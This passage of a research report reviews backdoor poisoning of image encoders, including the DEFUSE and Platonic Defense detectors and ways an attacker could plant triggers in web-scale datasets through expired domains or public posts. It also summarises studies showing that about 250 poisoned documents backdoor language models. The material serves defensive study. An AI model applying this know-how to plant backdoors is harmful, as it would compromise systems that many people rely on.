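DeDe worked reasonably well on tiny images, but on photographs of ordinary size both DeDe and DECREE did little better than guessing. Against Noisy Alignment, DECREE rated clean images more suspicious than images with the trigger. Larger images probably make DECREE's search harder, since a 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one.

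*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) attributes DeDe's weaknesses to its decoder. The original DeDe experiments used images of 64 by 64 pixels. Larger images are harder to rebuild, so the decoder also gets clean ones wrong. The decoder also receives a partly hidden copy of the image, so it can fill in the missing parts from the visible ones without using the encoder's features. In a test with traffic signs, a trigger 4 pixels wide succeeded 96% of the time, but the decoder rebuilt images with that trigger almost perfectly, which made them harder to detect.

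### Rebuilding images with a diffusion model

DEFUSE keeps the idea of rebuilding the image but takes away the partly hidden copy. It uses Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally works from text. The defender trains parts of it to accept the suspect encoder's features $f(x)$ instead and to generate a picture $G(f(x))$ from them. A feature vector doesn't contain enough detail to restore every pixel, so DEFUSE only checks whether the two pictures show the same kind of thing. It compares them with a trusted encoder $\phi$, in this case DINOv2:

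$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

Given a clean image of a teapot, the generator produces another teapot and the score is high. If the trigger makes the suspect encoder represent the teapot as a Rottweiler, the generator produces a dog, and the mismatch lowers the score.

The defender must be able to query the encoder, but doesn't need its weights, its training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The method also requires other images for training the generator, and a reference encoder without the same backdoor. In the ImageNet-100 experiments, the generator's training images came from the other 900 ImageNet categories. These images don't all have to be clean, since adding up to 30,000 poisoned images, or 3.3%, had little effect.

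Against the patch attack on a SimSiam encoder, DEFUSE found 85.2% of the images with the trigger, and 81.0% of the images it flagged contained the trigger. Against BLTO, the figures were 86.8% and 81.4%. DECREE and DeDe again performed close to random guessing on the patch attack, though DECREE did somewhat better on BLTO.

These numbers look less impressive for cleaning a training collection. The test set appears to be half clean and half triggered, because detectors that flag almost everything are right about half the time. In that case, the patch result implies that DEFUSE also flags about 20% of clean images:

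$$0.852 \times \frac{1 - 0.81}{0.81} \approx 0.20$$

In a collection of 130,000 images with 650 poisoned ones, it would flag about 550 poisoned images and 26,000 clean ones, so only one in 48 flagged images would be poisoned.

A further test confirms the problem. Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of a collection with the patch attack and allowed each defense to remove at most 10% of the images. DEFUSE removed 43.8% of the poisoned images, PatchSearch without its final classifier removed 23.1%, and DeDe removed 12.2%, when removing images at random would catch 10%. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 49.1% of the time with DEFUSE, compared with 51.2% without any defense. (The 51.2% is the same figure as in the main experiments, where 650 images were poisoned, so the defended encoders may have started with twice as many.)

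Adding a classifier like the one in PatchSearch solved the problem for both methods. PatchSearch then removed 98.3% of the poisoned images and DEFUSE removed 99.8%, and both brought the attack's success rate below 1%. So for an ordinary patch, the much simpler PatchSearch is almost as good. DEFUSE should be more useful against faint triggers, but the retraining test didn't include CTRL or BLTO.

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also add noise to an image to make the original and the rebuilt picture more similar, as measured with DINOv2. Noise of up to 16 levels out of 255 lowered the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the image before the check brought the AUC back up to 0.90.

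### Comparing an encoder with independent ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares feature vectors directly instead of using the image generator. The name comes from the hypothesis that large encoders become more alike as they improve, even when different groups train them on different data. If several independent encoders give a picture the features of a teapot and one gives it the features of a Rottweiler, that encoder is suspect.

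Features from different encoders can't be compared number by number, so the defender trains a small network to judge whether they fit together. In the main version, it receives the suspect encoder's features $z$ and those of two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. It converts each into a vector of the same length, written $h$ for the suspect encoder and $h_1, \dots, h_K$ for the $K$ references, and calculates

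$$\text{score} = a \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sim}(h, h_k) + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned constants. During training, the network sees features that come from the same clean image and mismatched features that come from different images, and learns to give the matched ones higher scores. It needs neither labels nor examples of the trigger. At test time, a low score marks an image as suspicious.

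Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the average gap between matched and mismatched scores is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's features and the references. The more the encoders have in common, the easier a mismatch is to detect. However, the theorem covers features from two randomly chosen images. If the attacker's target is the Rottweiler and the picture shows a Doberman, the backdoored features may fit the references quite well.

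A second version of the network repairs features instead of rejecting images. It learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's features, using the references as a guide. If the trigger makes the encoder mistake a teapot for a Rottweiler, the network moves the image's features back towards "teapot". Chen and colleagues tested it on a DINO encoder with seven attacks, including the patch attack, CTRL, BLTO, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment. The average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4%, and accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 0.6% to 66.5%. Noisy Alignment still succeeded 18.2% of the time, but training the detector and the repair network together lowered that to 4.2%.

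The undefended success rate of 99.2% is much higher than poisoned images usually achieve, especially with the patch attack and CTRL, possibly because the paper's attacker controls the pretraining. A weaker backdoor that moves features only partway to the target might be easier to remove but harder to detect.

A team with the two trusted encoders this defense uses could often build its classifier directly on DINOv2 instead of repairing the suspect encoder. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 77.5% with the repair, which suggests that some of the repaired features' quality comes from the trusted encoders. The defense makes more sense when the suspect encoder is already part of a larger system, or when it is better than the public ones at a specialized task.

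The reference encoders have to be free of the same backdoor, although they too learned from huge collections that nobody inspected by hand. Chen and colleagues tested this with four reference encoders. The attack never succeeded when all four were clean or when DINOv2 was the only reference with the backdoor. It succeeded 25.7% of the time when SigLIP2 was the only one, 70.3% when both had it, and every time when all four did. An attacker would have to get the same trigger into several independently trained encoders, which is harder than poisoning one, unless their developers collect images from the same places.

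## Whether an attacker could poison a web-scale image collection

In the experiments so far, researchers put poisoned images directly into the training set and later pasted the trigger onto the test images. An attacker on the open web can't do either. For the attack to work, someone has to collect the poisoned images, and enough of them have to pass the automatic selection that follows to change the encoder. Someone then has to use the encoder for a task that includes the target category, and the attacker has to get an image containing the trigger into that person's classifier.

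### Percentages and counts

Many attacks on ImageNet-100 poison 0.5% of the images, or about 650. Poisoning the same share of the collections used to train large encoders would take far more images.

| Collection | Images | Poisoned images at 0.5% | Poisoning rate with 650 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 130,000 | 650 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 6,400 | 0.05% |
| DINOv2's collection | 142 million | 710,000 | 0.0005% |
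| A collection of one billion | 1,000 million | 5 million | 0.00007% |

The encoder SEER learned from a billion random public Instagram images, and Saha and colleagues are sure that nobody inspected those images for poison. Five million poisoned images, or 0.5% of the collection, could plausibly go unnoticed, but an attacker would still have to supply them. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) considered similar rates for CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images. They concluded that an attacker would have to alter a million images, which they called unrealistic.

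The last column can also be read in a much more worrying way. If the attack needs about 650 images however large the collection is, one person could supply them. For DINOv2's collection, that is about 1,000 times fewer images than if the number needed grows in proportion to the collection.

### Getting the images collected

An attacker who posts images can't be sure that anyone will collect them. The image pool for DINOv3 came from public Instagram posts, so anyone with an account could have contributed to it. Instagram had already moderated the posts, but moderation is meant to catch harmful content, and a poisoned image can look harmless, such as a photo of a dog next to a small colored square.

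In some collections, an attacker can replace images that are already listed. Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was published. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the picture at an address can change in the meantime. Domain names expire, and whoever registers an expired one controls the images that users later download from it.

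Carlini and colleagues found that in 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 a year or less on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any dataset they studied. For LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. Older lists usually contain more expired domains, but even new ones have some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had expired by the time it was released. On that day, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, or about 750,000 images. The researchers also registered a few expired domains, logged the requests without serving any images, and counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month.

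A poisoning rate of 0.5% would still be very hard to reach by buying expired domains. Only 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains, so the attacker would need to control about 70% of those images. In LAION-2B-en, the English part of a later and larger list, the share was 0.29%, so even buying every expired domain would not have been enough to reach 0.5%.

The main remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image with the list. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so the download tool can discard any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six adopted their recommended checks. But websites also resize and replace images for innocent reasons. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by August 2022, so a strict check would have discarded about 45% of the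 list. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more images, but a determined attacker can fool them.

Hashes also do nothing about a picture that was already poisoned when the compilers found it.

Sites that publish periodic snapshots, such as Wikipedia, have a related problem. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will save a page could make a malicious edit just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if moderators removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommend randomizing the order in which pages enter a snapshot, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to undo malicious ones.

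Some vision encoders are still trained on images from URL lists like LAION. *SigLino* (2025) describes a training set of 200 million images selected from 2.3 billion in LAION and another web dataset, DFN. Buying expired domains would not have helped an attacker poison DINOv3, because its web images came from Meta's own platform, but the attacker could have posted pictures there for free.

### What automatic selection would remove

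Developers select images to improve their encoders. In a shortened training run, Siméoni and colleagues compared their raw Instagram pool with their final mix of selected images and public datasets. The mix raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, and accuracy on a dataset of plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. Although this selection isn't intended as a security measure, each step changes an attacker's chance of success.

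Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) describe the selection in most detail in *DINOv2*. They collected about 1.3 billion images from crawled web pages, filtered out unsafe content and blurred identifiable faces. The blurring would hinder an attacker whose target category is a particular person.

They then removed near-duplicates. A network built to detect copies turned each image into a vector, and two neighboring images counted as copies if their similarity was above 0.6. They put copies of copies in the same group and kept one image per group, which left 1.1 billion images.

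This step could make CorruptEncoder much less effective, because the attack repeats three cutouts of a dog across hundreds of backgrounds. If the network detects the cutouts, most of the 650 images could fall into a few groups. The patch attack, CTRL and BLTO would be less affected if every poisoned image started as a different, unpublished photograph. If the attacker altered photographs that were already on the web, each poisoned version could be grouped with its original, and the original might be kept instead.

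Oquab and colleagues next discarded images that were too similar to those in their evaluation datasets, using a stricter threshold of 0.45, which left 744 million images. The laboratory attacks on ImageNet-100 use altered ImageNet photographs, so this filter would probably have removed most of those exact images.

Carlini and Terzis warn against relying on duplicate removal for security. Tiny changes to an image defeat exact matching. The two researchers argue that an attacker will always be able to evade more sophisticated detectors too, because neural networks remain vulnerable to images designed to cause errors. Nobody seems to have tested the poisoned images described in this report against DINOv2's copy detector.

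In the last step, retrieval, Oquab and colleagues took the 32 most similar web images for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k training images, and the four most similar for each of the 14.2 million images in the larger ImageNet-22k. These matches supplied 98 million of the 142 million images. For small datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and sampled from the clusters that matched each dataset.

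Retrieval filled about 125 million places from 744 million candidate images, so an average image had at most a 17% chance of being selected. A photo of a Rottweiler with a small square added should have a higher chance, because it resembles the Rottweilers among the ImageNet images used for the search, while a composite that is half dog and half street scene should have a lower one. Each search image has a fixed number of places, so a poisoned image that is selected also displaces a clean one.

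DINOv3 relied more on clustering. Siméoni and colleagues grouped the 17 billion images at five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones, and sampled them so that common subjects would not dominate. This kept about one image in ten. At that rate, 65 of 650 posted images would remain, a number that had almost no effect on MoCo v2 even in ImageNet-100. Ordinary dog photographs would probably be kept less often than average, because balanced sampling takes a smaller fraction of crowded clusters, while strange composites might be kept more often. A second part of the training data came from retrieval, as in DINOv2, which gave each image another chance of being selected.

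The encoder used to select training images could itself be a weak point. DINOv3's clustering used DINOv2's features, and *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a DINOv2 encoder to retrieve about 143 million images from a pool of 2 billion. If DINOv2 had a backdoor, it could group a picture of a teapot containing the trigger with pictures of Rottweilers, and so influence which images later encoders learn from. Chen and colleagues also treat DINOv2 as a trusted reference in their defense, so a single compromised encoder could affect both the image selection and the defense.

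As a security measure, developers could screen selected images with a classifier trained to recognize known attacks, as Gupta and Passerone (2026) propose in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*.

### Controlling half of a category

In ImageNet-100, 650 poisoned images are half of all the Rottweilers. DINOv2's collection has many more Rottweilers. It retrieves 32 similar web images for each of the roughly 1,300 in ImageNet-1k alone, which gives about 41,600 images, though some will be other dark dogs or repeats. Poisoning 650 of these would affect only 1.6% of them. Poisoning half would take about 20,800 images, or 0.015% of the whole collection. An attacker who needs half of the category therefore needs 34 times fewer images than a poisoning rate of 0.5% would require, but 32 times more than the laboratory attack used.

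The share of a category's images that are poisoned may matter more than the overall poisoning rate, because the overall rate depends on unrelated images. Adding a million pictures of bridges to ImageNet-100 would lower the overall rate from 0.5% to 0.06%, but the mixture of clean and poisoned Rottweilers would stay the same. Adding clean Rottweilers would make the encoder better at recognizing the dog without the square, so the square would help it less when it matches two views of a poisoned image.

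The share of a category's images that are poisoned may not matter much, however. No matter how many clean Rottweilers there are, every picture with the square still shows a Rottweiler, so the square still perfectly predicts the category. The experiment on ten kinds of cat supports this a little, because a weak backdoor formed even though nine tenths of the cat photographs were clean.

An attacker could choose a rare category, such as a new product, and supply most of its pictures. But retrieval selects for images that resemble existing datasets, so it may leave the product out. Balanced clustering tends to keep more images of rare subjects. Rare categories are the easiest to dominate, but they may be the least useful to attack because classifiers are less likely to include them.

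### A fixed share or a fixed number

For language models, the best evidence suggests that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

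The same pattern appeared with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and with poisoned fine-tuning data. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

There are good reasons to doubt that image encoders behave like language models here, and so to doubt that a few hundred surviving images would be enough to poison a collection of any size. A poisoned document contains both the trigger and the response the attacker wants, and a language model is trained to predict one from the other. An unlabeled image contains no such response, so the encoder has to connect the trigger square with Rottweilers indirectly. Clean text also contains practically nothing that competes with "this phrase leads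 to gibberish", whereas a bigger image collection usually contains more clean images of Rottweilers, which compete with the poisoned ones.

Whether the damage depends on the fraction or the number of poisoned samples isn't fully settled for language models either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites both recent work that models the damage as a function of the poisoned fraction and the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough.

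Some evidence comes from captioned images, although these are easier to attack. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor with 300 poisoned images among 3 million, and it worked about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with text descriptions. When they targeted a single chosen image, three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. The lower success rate with more poisoned examples hints that extra clean data can weaken an attack, but the two datasets differ in more than size.

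*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poisoning rate fixed and varied the size of the dataset. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then leveled off. This is evidence against the idea that only the rate matters, but it doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned examples would keep working as clean data grows, because the number of poisoned examples grew too.

In the largest of these tests, Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the predicted category of one chosen image in 60% of cases. They didn't control the captions, but they used them to choose which images to replace. Making a model misclassify one known image is also much easier than making a trigger work on any image.

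The experiments covered here on encoders trained only on images used no dataset larger than ImageNet-1k. The 2026 comparison by Dai and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder works regardless of the size of the pretraining dataset, but they limited their main experiments to 100 ImageNet categories because they lacked computing power.

The whole-category attacks by Saha and colleagues poisoned about 1,300 images in both ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-1k, keeping the poisoned share of the category fixed as well. The success rate still fell, from an average of 34% in ImageNet-100 to about 2% for the Rottweiler in ImageNet-1k, or about 10% counting similar breeds. But the ImageNet-1k result covers only one category, and the classifier had ten times as many categories to choose from, so the drop may not be due to the extra clean images.

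How many times the encoder sees each poisoned image also matters. The patch experiments with MoCo v2 made 200 passes over ImageNet-100. DINOv2's largest encoder trained for 625,000 steps of 3,072 images, or about 13.5 passes over its collection if every image was equally likely to appear. DINOv3's first phase ran for a million steps of 4,096 images, and nine tenths of the batches came from outside ImageNet-1k, so it made at most about 2.2 passes over the 1,689 million clustered web images.

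| Training run | Passes | Times the encoder sees any of 650 poisoned images | Poisoned images needed for 130,000 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 | 200 | 130,000 | 650 |
| DINOv2 | about 13.5 | about 8,800 | about 9,600 |
| DINOv3, clustered web images | at most 2.2 | at most 1,400 | about 60,000 |

The comparison is rough because DINOv3 makes ten views of an image each time it trains on it, while MoCo v2 makes two, so DINOv3 learns more each time. Larger encoders may also need fewer examples. Still, even if only the total number of times an encoder trains on the poisoned images matters, a few hundred of them would have far less opportunity to influence these encoders than in the laboratory.

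DINOv3's training schedule adds another obstacle. One batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k, or about 320 passes over that dataset. Training therefore used clean ImageNet images of Rottweilers about 416,000 times. An attacker who targets a category outside ImageNet would avoid competing with these clean images.

A useful experiment would train image-only encoders on collections of 130,000, 1.3 million and 14 million images, each containing the same 650 poisoned images. One series would keep the number of clean Rottweilers constant, and another would let it grow with the collection. Researchers would need to report how often each encoder trained on the poisoned images.

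### Reaching a classifier that matters

Large encoders give an attacker many possible victims. Siméoni and colleagues promote DINOv3 as an encoder that works well without fine-tuning, so many users will train only a small classifier on top. That favors the attacker, because fine-tuning considerably weakened the patch attack in earlier tests. The attacker doesn't need to know who the users are, but at least one of them has to care about the target category. Researchers still disagree about whether the attack also depends on that category being absent from the pretraining data.

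Many users run one of the smaller versions that Meta distilled from the original encoder. Distillation worked well as a defense when the images used for it were clean. It might not help if they come from the same poisoned pool, because the smaller encoder could then be trained on images with the trigger too.

The attacker also has to show the trigger to the victim's system. This is easy if the system accepts uploads, as a content filter does. Someone who only wants to get one picture past the filter can try repeatedly, so even a 10% success rate could be useful. It is harder if the system gets its images from a camera, because only a visible patch would work as a sticker, and the sticker may look smaller than the patch in the experiments and appear at different angles and in different light.

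Poisoning may not be worth the effort against a public encoder such as DINOv2, because anyone can download it and search for a pattern that disturbs its features, rather than wait for the next training run. A backdoor makes more sense against an encoder that its developer keeps private, or for an attacker who wants one simple trigger to work across many classifiers.

### Looking for real cases

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a list of about 3 million captioned images, they found one such domain among those that hosted more than ten images. A domain reseller had bought it and was serving advertisements. For LAION-400M, they compared the original 2021 features with downloads from April and August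 2022. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious.

This search could find only images that were changed after the list came out, so it would have missed any that were poisoned earlier, as well as everything in private collections. For LAION-400M, it also counted an image as changed only if its CLIP features had a similarity below 0.99 to the original's, so it might have missed images with a faint trigger.
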